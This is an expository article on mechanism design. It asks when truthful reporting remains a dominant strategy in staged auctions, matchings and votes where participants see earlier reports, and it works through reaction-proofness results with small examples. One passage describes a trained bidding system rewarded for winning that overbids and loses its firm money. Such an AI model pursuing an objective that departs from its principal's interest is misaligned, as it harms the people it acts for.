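# Does truthful reporting stay a dominant strategy when AI systems report in rounds and see what others have said?

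## Truthful reporting, dominant strategies and reporting in rounds

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and computer science that studies rules for reaching a decision among participants with different aims, such as who wins an auction, which student gets a place at which school, or which candidate takes office. The right decision depends on what the participants want, but only they know what they want, and some may gain by misstating it. Under certain rules, no participant can do better than to report the truth, whatever the others report, provided that all reports arrive at once. Whether this guarantee still holds when reports arrive in stages, and when AI systems do the reporting, depends largely on what each participant learns before reporting.

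A participant's *type* is its private information, usually its preferences over outcomes or its value for an item. A *social choice rule* is a function from everyone's types to an outcome. The simplest way to carry out such a rule is the *direct mechanism*, in which everyone reports a full type at the same time and the designer applies the rule to the reports. A rule is *strategy-proof* if truthful reporting in its direct mechanism is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is at least as good for each participant as any other strategy, whatever strategies the others use. Wang and Zheng (2025) state the condition formally in *On the Dominance of Truth-telling in Gradual Mechanisms*. If f is the rule, t a participant's true type, t′ any false report and r any list of the others' reports, then the participant must like f(t, r) at least as much as f(t′, r).

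Truthful reporting is not a dominant strategy under many familiar rules. For example, in an auction where the winner pays her own bid, a bidder who values the item at 10 and faces a rival bid of 8 earns nothing by bidding 10 and nearly 2 by bidding just over 8.

### The sealed second-price auction

Charging the winner the second-highest bid fixes the problem. William Vickrey analysed this *second-price auction* in 1961, though stamp dealers had used it to sell to collectors since at least 1893, according to *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024).

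Suppose the same bidder, who values the item at 10, is in a sealed-bid auction, where nobody sees another's bid before making their own. Only the highest rival bid matters to her. If it is 8, any bid above 8, including 10, wins the item at a price of 8 and leaves her a profit of 2, while any bid below 8 leaves her with nothing. If it is 12, she could win only by bidding above 12, and she would then pay 12 for something worth 10 to her and lose 2. Bidding 10 instead loses the auction and costs her nothing, which is the best she can do.

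| Her bid | Profit if the highest rival bid is 8 | Profit if the highest rival bid is 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 13 | 2 | −2 |

The same reasoning works for any rival bid p. Her own bid determines only whether she buys at price p. Bidding 10 ensures that she buys when p is below 10 and stays out when p is above it, which is what she wants. At p = 10 she gains nothing either way. She doesn't need to predict the rival bids or judge whether her rivals are clever or honest.

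This proof assumes that the rival bid stays at p while her own bid moves from 7 to 10 to 13. That assumption is safe in a sealed auction, because a rival who cannot see her bid cannot make his own depend on it. It may not be safe when reports arrive in stages.

### Reporting in stages

Game theorists draw a staged procedure as a tree, with a node for each point at which someone acts and a branch for each possible action. Ron's *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* gives a small example. Two bidders compete for an item under the second-price rule, with ties going to the second bidder. Each values the item at either 1 or 2. The first bidder reports 1 or 2, and the second hears this report before making his own. The tree therefore has one node at the top, where the first bidder acts, two nodes below it, where the second bidder acts, and four endpoints, each with a winner.

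A strategy in such a tree is a plan that specifies an action for every situation in which the participant might have to act. The first bidder has two plans, to report 1 or to report 2. The second bidder has four. He can always report 1, always report 2, repeat the first bidder's report, or report the other number. A truthful second bidder would use one of the first two plans, depending on his value, and never the other two.

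If the second bidder reports without having heard the first, his two nodes become a single *information set*, a group of histories that a participant cannot tell apart when it has to act. A plan can prescribe only one action for each information set, so he is back to two plans, and the procedure is a sealed auction even if he reports an hour later. *Credible Mechanisms* (Akbarpour and Li, 2018) describes an auctioneer who telephones the participants one at a time, gives each a message and lists the acceptable replies. The message corresponds to the information set, and the order of the calls matters only through what the messages disclose.

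With ten possible bids, the second bidder in a sealed auction has ten plans. If he hears the first bid exactly, he can choose any of ten replies to each of ten bids, which makes ten billion plans. A dominant strategy must be the first bidder's best choice whatever the others do, so in the open auction it must be best against all ten billion.

In Ron's tiny tree, truthful reporting stays dominant despite the extra plans. A first bidder who values the item at 1 earns zero whatever she reports, since she can only win at a price of 1. If she values it at 2, reporting 1 earns zero, because the second bidder wins ties, and reporting 2 never earns less than that. With a wider range of bids, truthful reporting can fail to be dominant. Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak (2022), in *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design*, consider a serial second-price auction in which each bidder hears all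 the earlier bids. The first bidder values the item at 10, and the others plan to bid 9 if she bids 10 and 0 otherwise. If she bids truthfully, she wins the item for 9 and makes a profit of 1, whereas a bid of 11 wins it for nothing and makes a profit of 10. It is hard to see why the others would adopt such a plan, but a dominant strategy must do at least as well as any alternative against every plan they could adopt.

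A procedure that runs in rounds can ask participants about their types gradually. In what Wang and Zheng call a *gradual mechanism*, an administrator sends each active participant a form that lists non-overlapping categories of types. The participant ticks one category, and a later form may divide that category further. With each form, the administrator may include a message about what others have ticked. Truthful reporting means always ticking the category that contains one's true type. The administrator stops once the answers determine the outcome. One example is an *ascending clock auction*, where the price rises and bidders only choose whether to stay or leave. A bidder who stays at a price of 7 has reported that her value is above 7.

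Wang and Zheng show that a gradual mechanism, in which participants report in stages, can make truthful reporting dominant only if the underlying rule is strategy-proof. They also show that if the rule is strategy-proof, truthful reporting stays dominant whenever nobody learns anything about the others before reporting. Learning about the others can undermine this, but only where somebody can react to the information in a way that leaves another participant worse off for having reported truthfully.

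### Dominant, obviously dominant and ex-post

The serial auction suggests a weaker standard that ignores plans no truthful bidder would follow. A stronger standard requires that a participant be able to see the advantage of truthfulness without working through cases.

| Standard | What it requires of a strategy | What it assumes about the others |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously dominant | Where a deviation first parts from the strategy, the worst outcome of following it is at least as good as the best outcome of deviating | Nothing, and the participant need not match up outcomes case by case |
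| Dominant | It does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever strategies the others use | Nothing; they may act irrationally |
| Ex-post equilibrium | It does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the others' types | They follow their own prescribed strategies |

An obviously dominant strategy is always dominant, and if everyone's prescribed strategy is dominant, the strategies together form an ex-post equilibrium. But a dominant strategy may not be obviously dominant, and strategies can form an ex-post equilibrium without being dominant.

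The clock auction is the usual illustration of the stronger standard. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, imagines a bidder who values the item at 10. If she leaves when the clock stands at 7, she is certain to get nothing. If she stays, planning to leave at 10, getting nothing is the worst that can happen, so staying is obviously right. In the sealed auction, the same bidder compares a bid of 10 with a bid of 11. A bid of 10 might lose and a bid of 11 might win at a price of 3, so the best case of the lie beats the worst case of the truth, even though 11 does no better than 10 against any particular set of rival bids. To see that truth is best, she has to hold the rival bids fixed and compare the two bids case by case. Li proved that the obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that someone unable to reason case by case could still recognise as dominant.

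The serial auction shows the difference between the two lower rows of the table. A truthful bidder bids his value no matter what he has heard. If all the later bidders are truthful, the first bidder's bid does not affect the rival bid she faces, so the sealed-auction proof applies and bidding truthfully is her best choice. Truthful bidding is therefore an ex-post equilibrium but not a dominant strategy.

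In a direct mechanism this gap cannot open. Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues (2020), in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness*, note that a simultaneous procedure meets one standard if and only if it meets the other. When all report at once, the only thing another participant can do is send some report, and any report it might send is the one that a truthful participant of some type would have sent. Guarding against every truthful type therefore guards against every strategy. In rounds, a participant can also behave like one type after hearing one thing and like a different type after hearing another, and the equivalence breaks down. (All this assumes *private values*, meaning that what others know would not change a participant's own valuation.)

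### Why designers use rounds

Since simultaneous reports are safe, reporting in rounds needs a justification. The best known is that rounds make decisions easier. Li's 2024 article describes laboratory experiments in which people soon learned to bid truthfully in ascending auctions but kept making large mistakes in sealed ones, although the two formats are equivalent in theory. An organiser's assurance that truthful reporting is best is a poor substitute for seeing why, because the organiser can be wrong. The National Resident Matching Program, which places American medical graduates in their first jobs, once wrongly told applicants that its algorithm made truthful rankings their best choice, and Google later made a similar mistake about its advertising auctions.

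Reporting in rounds can also limit disclosure. A losing bidder in a sealed second-price auction reveals her exact valuation, though the auctioneer needed to know only that it fell below a threshold. As a practical example of the risk, Haupt and Hitzig (2021), in *Contextually Private Mechanisms*, cite a lawsuit in which Texas and other plaintiffs accuse Google of using advertisers' past bids to set individual minimum prices against them. An auctioneer who asks in stages can stop once she has enough information. But Haupt and Hitzig prove that no sequence of yes-or-no questions to individual bidders can carry out a second-price auction without the designer learning more than the outcome requires. Questions about how many bidders would pay a given price can, because they don't identify the bidders.

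Full reports can also be very long. In a combinatorial auction, where bidders can bid for bundles of items, a full type contains a value for every possible bundle, and thirty items make more than a billion bundles. Asking only for information that affects the decision can make reports much shorter. Rubinstein and colleagues observe that turning a staged procedure into a single simultaneous round increases the number of bits at most exponentially, and their examples show that an exponential increase is sometimes unavoidable.

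The remaining reason is that the auctioneer may cheat. A bidder who bids 100 in a sealed second-price auction and is charged 99 cannot tell whether somebody bid 99 or the auctioneer made the figure up. In an ascending auction, an auctioneer who invents rival bids risks losing the real bidder and the sale. Akbarpour and Li prove that, under standard assumptions, a revenue-maximising auction in which only the winner pays can have any two of the following properties but not all three: sealed bids, strategy-proofness, and no incentive for the auctioneer to cheat undetected. The ascending auction has the last two, but its bids are not sealed.

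### What a learned reporter changes

A *learned reporter* is an AI system that learns how to report through training. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) built an early version for combinatorial auctions. Their language-model proxies act as intermediaries between a bidder and the auction, and ask in ordinary language what the bidder wants. The most promising design reached approximately efficient outcomes with a fifth of the queries that a classical method needed.

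Replacing a person with such a system does not change whether truthful reporting is dominant. That depends on the tree, the information sets, the outcome at each endpoint and the preferences participants may have, not on who carries out a strategy or how they came to adopt it. In *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, Bade and Gonczarowski (2016) treat strategy-proofness as a property of the social choice rule and obvious strategy-proofness as a property of the procedure that implements it. Dominance in rounds is also a property of the procedure, because the sealed and serial auctions apply the same rule but only the sealed one makes truthful reporting dominant.

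Dominance also protects an honest participant against trained systems, however odd their learned strategies. Ex-post equilibrium does so only if the other systems follow their prescribed strategies, which someone would have to check.

First, training can change the system's objective. In the proofs, "best" means best by the reporter's own preferences. Suppose a firm's bidding system was trained with rewards for winning, regardless of price. In a second-price auction for an item worth 10 to the firm, it may bid 50 against a rival's 12, so the firm pays 12 and loses 2. The proofs still hold, because the bid served the system's own objective well. But that objective differed from the firm's, and no auction format can fix the mismatch.

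A system with the right objective may still miss the dominant strategy. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, found that four older language models bid too low on average in sealed-bid auctions and bid closer to their values in clock auctions. But *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that strategy-proof matching rules work even better with language models than with people.

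Reading other participants' messages can also change what the reporter believes, which violates an assumption of the proof. The bidder in the sealed auction knew that the item was worth 10 to her, whatever others reported. But a language model that estimates a painting's resale price at 10, and then sees two well-informed bidders drop out at 6, has good reason to reconsider, so its truthful report can change. When values depend on what others know, truthful reporting is generally not a dominant strategy even if everyone reports at once. Suppose an auctioneer calculates what the painting is worth to one bidder partly from another bidder's report. If the other bidder exaggerates, the auctioneer may charge the honest bidder more than the painting is worth to her, and she would have done better to report a lower value. *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (2018) therefore uses ex-post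 equilibrium as the strongest guarantee available in such cases.

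## How reactions to revealed reports defeat truthfulness, and the condition that prevents it

Once participants can see earlier reports, they can react to them, and a participant who tells the truth may then do worse than if it had lied. Two small procedures show how this happens. Both implement strategy-proof rules, so truthfulness fails only because participants report in rounds.

### Two procedures that fail

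The first is the serial second-price auction described earlier, in which the rivals bid 9 after the first bidder's truthful bid of 10 but 0 after a bid of 11. Bidding 11 raises her profit from 1 to 10, but only because it changes the rivals' bids. Under the same second-price rule, bids of 10 and 11 both earn her 1 against a fixed rival bid of 9, and both earn her 10 against a fixed rival bid of 0.

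Following their plan against these two bids may leave the rivals no worse off than bidding truthfully, so the plan need not be irrational. A rival who values the item at 5 loses the auction to a bid of 10 whether he bids 5 or 9, and he loses to a bid of 11 whether he bids 5 or 0. The plan could make him worse off only if the first bidder bid less than 5, and he could bid truthfully in that case without changing the example.

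Dobzinski and colleagues prove a result about such price differences for procedures with payments and public messages. Suppose a participant can choose between two messages, each of which some type would send, and could get the same item after either one. If everyone has a dominant strategy, then for any fixed set of messages that others send at the same moment, she must pay the same price in every outcome where she gets that item after either message. Otherwise the others could respond in ways that lead to a high price after one message and a low price after the other. The first bidder in a serial auction can win at many prices after either bid, so she has no dominant strategy. Truthful reporting stayed dominant in the earlier auction with values of 1 and 2 because she can win there only by reporting 2, and only at a price of 1.

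Reactions to revealed reports can also defeat truthfulness when no money is involved. In the first version of their paper, Wang and Zheng consider a *serial dictatorship*, a rule under which participants take turns to receive their favourite remaining item. Suppose Ann chooses first, Bob second and Cara last from items a, b and c. Truthful reporting is dominant in the natural staged procedure, where Ann names her favourite, then Bob learns what she took and chooses from the other two.

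Now suppose the organiser asks in the wrong order. Bob submits his full ranking first. The organiser tells Ann whether Bob ranked a at the top, and Ann then names her item. She plans to take a if he did and b otherwise. Bob's true ranking is a, b, c. If he reports it, Ann takes a and he gets b. If he reports b, a, c instead, Ann takes b and he gets a, his favourite.

Unlike the rival in the auction, Ann can make herself worse off by following her plan. She cannot prefer a to b and also b to a, so in one of the two cases she gives up the item she likes better. This doesn't matter for dominance, because a dominant strategy must be best against every plan, including those that hurt the people who follow them.

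The natural order also reveals a report, since Bob hears what Ann took. But Ann already has her item by then, and nothing Bob does can take it away. So whether a disclosure does harm depends on what the person who hears it can still do to the person who made the report.

### Reports as sets of types

Wang and Zheng state this idea precisely for gradual mechanisms, the staged procedures in which participants tick categories on successive forms. The first form divides all of a participant's possible types into categories, and each later form divides up the category it ticked before. A truthful participant therefore always finds exactly one category that contains its type. A participant that has lied may find none, because later forms only subdivide its false answer.

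Chew and Wang (2022), in *Information Design of Dynamic Mechanisms*, describe how to track what each participant has revealed and learned. A participant has revealed its own last answer and has learned which combinations of the others' types fit the histories in its current information set. In the misordered dictatorship, Bob has six possible rankings. If the organiser tells Ann that Bob put *a* first, two rankings remain possible for her, and if the organiser tells her that he did not, four remain.

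Many procedures that don't use forms can be converted to this format. The conversion deletes every action that no truthful participant would take and labels each remaining action with the set of types that would take it. For example, Ann's choice of a becomes the set of the two rankings that put a first. Chew and Wang note that this conversion works for several standards of good behaviour, including dominance.

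With actions written as sets of types, Wang and Zheng can restate dominance as a comparison between outcomes of the rule. Let f be the rule, t a participant's true type and t′ a false one, and let r and r′ be lists of types for the others. Truthful reporting is dominant for her if and only if

f(t, r) is at least as good for type t as f(t′, r′)

whenever the others could have plans under which they answer as r would if she reports t, and as r′ would if she reports t′.

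In a sealed procedure, the others' reports are the same whatever she reports, so r′ equals r and the condition reduces to strategy-proofness. In the serial auction, r can be a bid of 9 and r′ a bid of 0. Revealing more information makes more pairs of r and r′ possible, and each new pair adds a comparison that truthful reporting has to pass.

### Splitting, coalescing and illuminating

To find out which changes create dangerous pairs, Wang and Zheng break the difference between a staged procedure and a sealed one into small steps. They need only three kinds of step, none of which changes the rule.

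*Splitting* adds a superfluous question at the end. If a participant's last answer covers several types, the organiser asks that participant to be more specific. The reply doesn't affect the outcome, and no other participant hears it.

*Coalescing* merges two questions into one. If a participant learns nothing between filling in one form and receiving another, the organiser can print the finer categories on the earlier form.

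*Illuminating* divides one of a participant's information sets into two, so that the participant can tell apart histories that used to look the same. Because participants remember what they learn, the division carries over to their later information sets.

Splitting and coalescing cannot affect whether truthful reporting is dominant. After splitting, every old plan has two versions that lead to the same outcomes. After coalescing, every old plan has a counterpart that leads to the same outcome, and the other participants know the same things when they act as they did before.

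Illuminating is different because it creates new plans. The informed participant can now choose among its old plans according to the news it receives. This can make truthful reporting worse only for the other participants. The informed participant still faces the same plans from everyone else, and against any of them, each of its new plans leads to an outcome that it could already reach with an old one, so truthful reporting is as good for it as before. Likewise, the last bidder in the serial auction hears everything but can still safely bid truthfully, because nobody acts after him.

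Wang and Zheng illustrate the steps with two voters and three candidates, L, M and R. A type L voter ranks the candidates L, M, R, and a type R voter ranks them R, M, L. A type M voter likes M best and is indifferent between the other two. L wins if both voters report L, R wins if both report R, and M wins otherwise.

| | Voter 2 reports L | Voter 2 reports M | Voter 2 reports R |
|---|---|---|---|
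| Voter 1 reports L | L | M | M |
| Voter 1 reports M | M | M | M |
| Voter 1 reports R | M | M | R |

One staged procedure for this rule begins by asking voter 1 whether her type is M or one of the other two. Voter 2 hears the answer. If it was M, he says whether he is type M as well, though M wins in any case. If it was "L or R", he reports his exact type, and voter 1, without hearing his reply, then says which of L and R she is. Five steps turn this into a sealed vote:

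1. Splitting: when both voters' answers have already settled the election for M and voter 2 has said only that he is L or R, the organiser asks him which.
2. Coalescing: this extra question moves onto voter 2's first form, so he reports L, M or R at once.
3. Coalescing: voter 1's second question moves onto her first form, because she learned nothing between the two. Voter 2 still hears only whether she reported M.
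4. Illuminating in reverse: the organiser stops telling voter 2 whether she reported M.
5. Coalescing: voter 2 now learns nothing before he answers, so he can report at the same time as voter 1.

Wang and Zheng prove that an organiser can reduce every gradual mechanism to the direct mechanism. She first splits final answers until every ending identifies everyone's exact type. Then she looks at the last form that some participant might receive. If the participant has learned nothing since its previous form, she merges the two forms. If it has learned something but would receive the same form either way, she withholds what it learned. If the form depends on what it learned, she turns to the last form on the other branch and repeats the search, which must end because the tree is finite. Each time she merges forms or withholds information, the participant has fewer information sets, and she continues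 until everyone has just one.

### Which news is harmless

Only the illuminating steps need checking. Call the participant who receives the news the listener, and the participant whose report it reveals something about the speaker. With only these two participants, the test is short. Let t and t′ be two types of the speaker that the news allows the listener to tell apart, and let u and u′ be any two types that the listener could still report. Wang and Zheng call the step *incentive-preserving* if

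f(t, u) is at least as good for type t as f(t′, u′)

for all such types. The listener can choose u after hearing the truth and u′ after hearing the lie. The speaker's worst outcome after telling the truth must therefore be at least as good as her best outcome after lying.

With more participants, the others' types enter as well. Let w and w′ be lists of types for everyone except the speaker and the listener. The condition becomes

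f(t, u, w) is at least as good for type t as f(t′, u′, w′)

for every w and w′ that meet three requirements. The types t and w together must fit the first piece of news, t′ and w′ must fit the second, and some single set of plans must lead the remaining participants to answer as w would in the first case and as w′ would in the second. This last requirement keeps the test weaker than obvious dominance. It compares truth and lie separately for each set of plans that the remaining participants might have, and doesn't set the worst outcome under one set of plans against the best outcome under another.

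Wang and Zheng's first theorem is that a gradual mechanism for a strategy-proof rule makes truthful reporting dominant if and only if it can be connected to the direct mechanism by a chain of steps in which every illuminating step is incentive-preserving. The proof starts from the direct mechanism, where truthful reporting is dominant because the rule is strategy-proof, and works back along the chain. Splitting and coalescing, in either direction, keep truthful reporting dominant, and an illuminating step does so exactly when it meets the incentive-preserving condition.

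If an organiser discloses so much that truthful reporting stops being dominant, they can restore dominance only by disclosing less. Disclosing more cannot help because an illuminating step adds plans and removes none, so truthful reporting can be dominant after the step only if it was dominant before.

Both earlier examples fail this test. In the auction, t is 10, t′ is 11, u is 9 and u′ is 0, so the speaker makes a profit of 1 after telling the truth and 10 after lying. In the misordered dictatorship, Bob may get b if he tells the truth when he could have got a by lying.

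The two-voter election gives a different answer. Suppose the organiser tells voter 2 exactly what voter 1 reported.

| Voter 1's true type | Possible winners if she is truthful | Worst of these for her | Best winner she could get by lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | L or M | M | M |
| M | M | M | M |
| R | M or R | M | M |

If voter 1 is type L and reports L, the winner is L or M, whatever voter 2 does. If she falsely reports M, M wins. If she falsely reports R, the winner is M or R, and she prefers M to R. So no lie can get her a better result than the truth. The same argument, with L and R swapped, applies if she is type R. If she is type M, telling the truth guarantees that her favourite wins. Truthful reporting therefore remains dominant for voter 1 when voter 2 sees her report, even if he is determined to punish honesty. It is also dominant for voter 2, because voter 1 has already reported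 and cannot react to what he says.

### Reaction-proofness

Checking a long chain of steps is laborious, so Wang and Zheng also give a condition that applies directly to the finished procedure. A participant has an opportunity to react wherever two of its information sets follow the same earlier information set and the same answer. The participant has said the same things on both paths, so the two information sets differ only in what it has learned.

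A gradual mechanism is *reaction-proof* if no such opportunity can make a lie better than the truth for another participant. As in the illuminating test, the speaker must like the outcome after her true report at least as much as the outcome after a false one, whatever the listener reports in each case, as long as the other participants follow the same plans. Unlike that test, this condition also covers cases where the listener receives different forms after the true report and the false one.

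By the second theorem, a gradual mechanism for a strategy-proof rule makes truthful reporting dominant if and only if the mechanism is reaction-proof. Reaction-proofness is necessary because, if it fails, some listener has two replies, one to the truth and one to a lie, that together make the lie better for the speaker. The listener can plan to give each reply in its own case, and truthful reporting is not the speaker's best response to that plan.

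For the other direction, suppose truthful reporting is not dominant for some participant. Then, with the others' plans fixed, she can reach one ending by telling the truth and another, which she prefers, by lying. If one list of the others' types fitted their answers at both endings, strategy-proofness would rule out her gain. So at least one of the others must have given answers at the two endings that no single type could have given. That participant was following one plan, so it must have learned something that separated the two paths. At the last information set it passes through on both paths, it gives the same answer and then reaches two different information sets, which is an opportunity to react. If the procedure were reaction-proof, the gain would be impossible.

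Under the theorem, a designer can ignore every part of a procedure in which nobody can react to anybody else. Wang and Zheng give an example with four voters and five candidates, A to E. Each voter ranks the candidates either from A down to E or from E down to A. Four votes for the A end elect A, three elect B, two elect C, one elects D and none elects E. The voters report one after another, and the only information revealed is voter 1's vote, which only voter 3 learns. The table assumes that voter 1 prefers the A end.

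| Votes for the A end from voters 2 and 4 | Possible winners if voter 1 is truthful | Possible winners if voter 1 lies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C or D | D or E |
| 1 | B or C | C or D |
| 2 | A or B | B or C |

In every row, the worst outcome after the truth is the same as the best outcome after the lie, because voter 3 can at most cancel voter 1's vote by voting against her. Truthful voting therefore remains dominant. It is not obviously dominant, because across the whole table the worst outcome after the truth is D and the best outcome after a lie is B. Voter 1 has to compare the outcomes row by row to see that she loses nothing by voting truthfully.

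Suppose that voter 4 also learns how voter 1 voted, that voter 2 votes for the A end, and that voters 3 and 4 both plan to vote the opposite way to voter 1. If voter 1 votes truthfully, the A end gets two votes and C wins. If she lies, it gets three and B wins, which she prefers. Telling both voters 3 and 4 is therefore unsafe, even though telling either one alone was safe. A designer who tested each disclosure against the original sealed vote would miss this, but would find it by applying the full condition, which allows for reactions in the remaining participants' plans.

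### A simpler sufficient test

Working through every combination of plans is often impractical, so Wang and Zheng offer a stronger condition that is easier to check. They called it indifference reaction-proofness in 2025 and *strong reaction-proofness* in the 2026 revision. Wherever a listener can react to a speaker, all the outcomes still possible on at least one of the two paths must be equally good for the speaker, whatever her type. The third theorem states that if a gradual mechanism for a strategy-proof rule meets this condition, it is reaction-proof, and truthful reporting is therefore dominant.

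The proof replaces the others' actual reports with a common list. On the path after the truth, find the earliest point from which all remaining outcomes are equally good for the speaker, and do the same on the path after the lie. Strong reaction-proofness ensures that nobody has had the chance to react on both paths before these points. The others' answers up to there must therefore fit some single list of types, r. Three comparisons then finish the argument:

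- The actual outcome after the truth is as good for her as f(t, r), because nothing after the first point matters to her.
- f(t, r) is at least as good for her as f(t′, r), because the rule is strategy-proof.
- f(t′, r) is as good for her as the actual outcome after the lie, because nothing after the second point matters to her.

The properly ordered serial dictatorship passes this test because Ann has her item before Bob can react. The election also passes if voter 2 learns only whether voter 1 reported M, because a report of M settles the result. If he learns her exact report, the election fails. The winner may still be L or M after a report of L, and M or R after a report of R, so if voter 1 is type L, she still has a stake in the result after either report. Yet the earlier table showed that full disclosure does her no harm. Strong reaction-proofness is sufficient but not necessary for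 a procedure to be safe.

Wang and Zheng adapted the idea from a 2022 study by Andrew Mackenzie and Yu Zhou of procedures in which participants repeatedly choose their favourite option from a menu. Mackenzie and Zhou require that the speaker's assignment already be fixed, while Wang and Zheng require only that she be indifferent among the remaining possibilities. Wang and Zheng use their version to verify an ascending auction and a procedure for trading indivisible objects.

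The 2026 revision identifies exactly which strategy-proof rules cannot keep truthful reporting dominant once anything about the reports is revealed. It considers the smallest possible opportunity to react, in which a participant puts off choosing which of two types to report until the others have reported and it has learned the answer to one yes-or-no question about their reports. If every such opportunity would give somebody a reason to lie, no procedure that reveals anything can make truthful reporting dominant. If at least one opportunity gives nobody a reason to lie, Wang and Zheng can build a staged procedure around it that keeps truthful reporting dominant.

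For example, suppose two neighbours each report whether they enjoy playing loud music, and each may play it if and only if she says she does. Playing gives a neighbour a payoff of 1 if she enjoys it and −1 if she doesn't, and the other's music lowers her payoff by 5. Each neighbour's report controls only her own music, so the rule is strategy-proof. But if the second neighbour hears the first report, she can plan to ask to play only if the first does. A first neighbour who enjoys music then gets 1 − 5 = −4 by telling the truth and 0 by lying. The same problem arises if they report in the opposite order. Since each report is a single yes or no, it can't be revealed in smaller parts, so truthfulness is safe only if the reports are sealed until both neighbours have made them.

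### Lies that others can detect

Nagel and Saitto (2025), in *As-If Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, prove a similar inequality that is not limited to gradual mechanisms. They consider any procedure in which everyone has a dominant strategy, and suppose that one participant departs from hers. Another participant can detect the departure if it changes the information set at which he next acts. If he can, then with everyone else's plans held fixed, the worst outcome he could bring about after she follows her dominant strategy must be at least as good for her as the best outcome he could bring about after she departs from it.

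If the inequality failed, he could again use the hostile plan, choosing the bad continuation after the truth and the good one after the lie, and her strategy would not have been dominant. Unlike Wang and Zheng's theorems, this result covers procedures with random moves and procedures in which participants can contradict themselves. But it gives only a necessary condition, whereas reaction-proofness is also sufficient for gradual mechanisms of strategy-proof rules.

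The requirement becomes stricter when more participants learn about a report. Suppose the organiser of a sealed procedure tells everyone else whether a participant has reported a particular type, so that they can all react together. Nagel and Saitto point out that, for a participant of that type, the worst possible outcome after telling the truth must then be at least as good as the best possible outcome after lying, without holding anyone's behaviour fixed. Obvious dominance requires the same comparison. The four-voter election failed it, which is why a second listener could undermine truthfulness when a single listener could not.

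They add that in a sealed second-price auction, revealing any information about a bid stops truthful bidding from being a dominant strategy. Suppose there are many possible prices, and a rival can tell a bid of 6 from a bid of 10. If a bidder values the item at 10, the rival can outbid her when she bids honestly and bid nothing when she bids 6, so she gains by lying. Truthful bidding stays dominant in the small auction with values of 1 and 2 because a bid of 1 never wins there, so the rival can't reward a lie.

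Nagel and Saitto call one procedure more transparent than another if the two have the same tree but participants in the first can tell more histories apart. They show that if truthful reporting is dominant in a procedure, some more transparent version destroys that dominance, unless truthful reporting would be obviously dominant if everyone saw every earlier move. Truthful reporting is still an ex-post equilibrium in the more transparent version. The two-voter election can be made completely public without losing dominance, but the four-voter election cannot. Nagel and Saitto regard this as a dilemma, because experiments suggest that transparency can help people choose well. They propose a weaker standard, as-if dominance, for designers who want more transparency.

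### Conditions on the procedure and its organiser

Wang and Zheng assume finitely many participants and outcomes, and therefore finitely many possible rankings. They also assume that the procedure must end after a limited number of moves. These assumptions exclude a price that rises continuously but allow one that rises in whole units. Chance may enter only at the end, for instance to break a tie. Participants must also remember what they have said and learned.

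The ban on self-contradiction is more restrictive in practice. If a bidder can tell an auctioneer's chatbot that she would pay at most 8, and later that she would pay 12, the mechanism is not gradual. The theorems also don't cover what a participant should do after a mistake. Truthful reporting is dominant as a plan for the whole procedure, but a participant that has already given a false answer may have no truthful category left to choose.

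Wang and Zheng argue that little is lost, because any procedure with dominant strategies can be trimmed and relabelled until it becomes a gradual mechanism in which truthful reporting is dominant. The converse does not always hold, because trimming can remove actions that would make truthful reporting fail in the original procedure. Suppose that an auction website gives each bidder a button that cancels the sale, and that truthful bidders never press it. The trimmed auction has no button and may pass every test. But on the real website, a losing bidder who sees another bidder's report could plan to cancel the sale if that report is honest and let it go through if it is a lie, which could make lying the better choice for the other bidder. A designer has to remove such actions from the procedure itself or check them separately.

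All the results also depend on what participants actually learn, which may differ from what the organiser promised to tell them. A leaked report is in effect an illuminating step that nobody has tested. Dobzinski and colleagues note that private channels between participants and the organiser help only if the channels are secure and participants trust the organiser not to leak their messages. In their own model, every message is public.

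Nagel and Saitto show that the more a participant can observe, the fewer sequences of events are consistent with the announced rules, and the easier it is to notice an organiser who breaks them. An organiser who hides reports to keep truthful reporting dominant therefore also makes her own cheating harder to detect.

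## Procedures that reveal information and stay truthful

Several staged procedures reveal a good deal of information and still keep truthful reporting dominant. They usually do this by revealing a report only when others' reactions can no longer hurt the agent who made it.

### The ascending clock

Wang and Zheng study a clock auction in which values and prices are whole numbers from 1 to some maximum. At each price, a bidder who stays reports a value above that price, and a bidder who leaves reports a value equal to it. If two or more stay, the price rises by 1. If exactly one stays, she wins and pays the current price. If all the remaining bidders leave together, the auctioneer sells to one of them, chosen by lot, at the current price. The auctioneer also draws lots if several bidders are still in at the maximum price.

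In this auction, decisions at earlier prices can be public. Suppose the price is 7 and the auctioneer announces who left at 5. Anyone who left at 5 has lost, because the auction continued without her, so leaving was worth zero however the others react. By staying, a bidder who values the item at 10 could get at least zero, since she could still leave at 10, and one who values it at 5 could get at most zero, so neither had a reason to lie.

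Revealing decisions at the current price needs more care, because a bidder who leaves may still win the lottery. Wang and Zheng give an example with two bidders and two prices, 1 and 2. The first bidder values the item at 2. The second hears her decision at price 1 before making his own, and plans to copy it. If she truthfully stays, he stays too, the price reaches 2, and she earns 0 whether she wins or not. If she leaves, he leaves too, and she has an even chance of buying the item for 1. Lying therefore raises her expected profit from 0 to 0.5.

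With three bidders, an auction can reveal some information about decisions at the current price without undermining truthful bidding. The first two bidders decide at the same time whether to stay, and the third learns only whether both stayed. The first bidder's decision affects what the third learns only if the second stays, and in that case the first bidder is certain to lose the auction if she leaves.

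| First bidder's value, when the second has stayed | Her expected profit if she stays | Her expected profit if she leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, whatever the third bidder does | 0 |
| 1 | −1/2 if the third leaves, −1/3 if he stays | 0 |

A low-value bidder who falsely stays in suffers a loss, and the third bidder's reaction changes only the size of that loss. The same reasoning applies to the second bidder.

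Wang and Zheng extend this idea to any number of bidders and prices. In their auction, bidders decide one after another at each price whether to stay or leave, and everyone knows all the decisions at earlier prices. While fewer than two bidders have stayed at the current price, the next bidder learns only that fewer than two have stayed. Once two have stayed, she learns every decision so far. By then the price is certain to rise, so anyone who has left is out for good. If a bidder's decision determines whether one or two bidders stay, somebody else has stayed, and she would lose by leaving.

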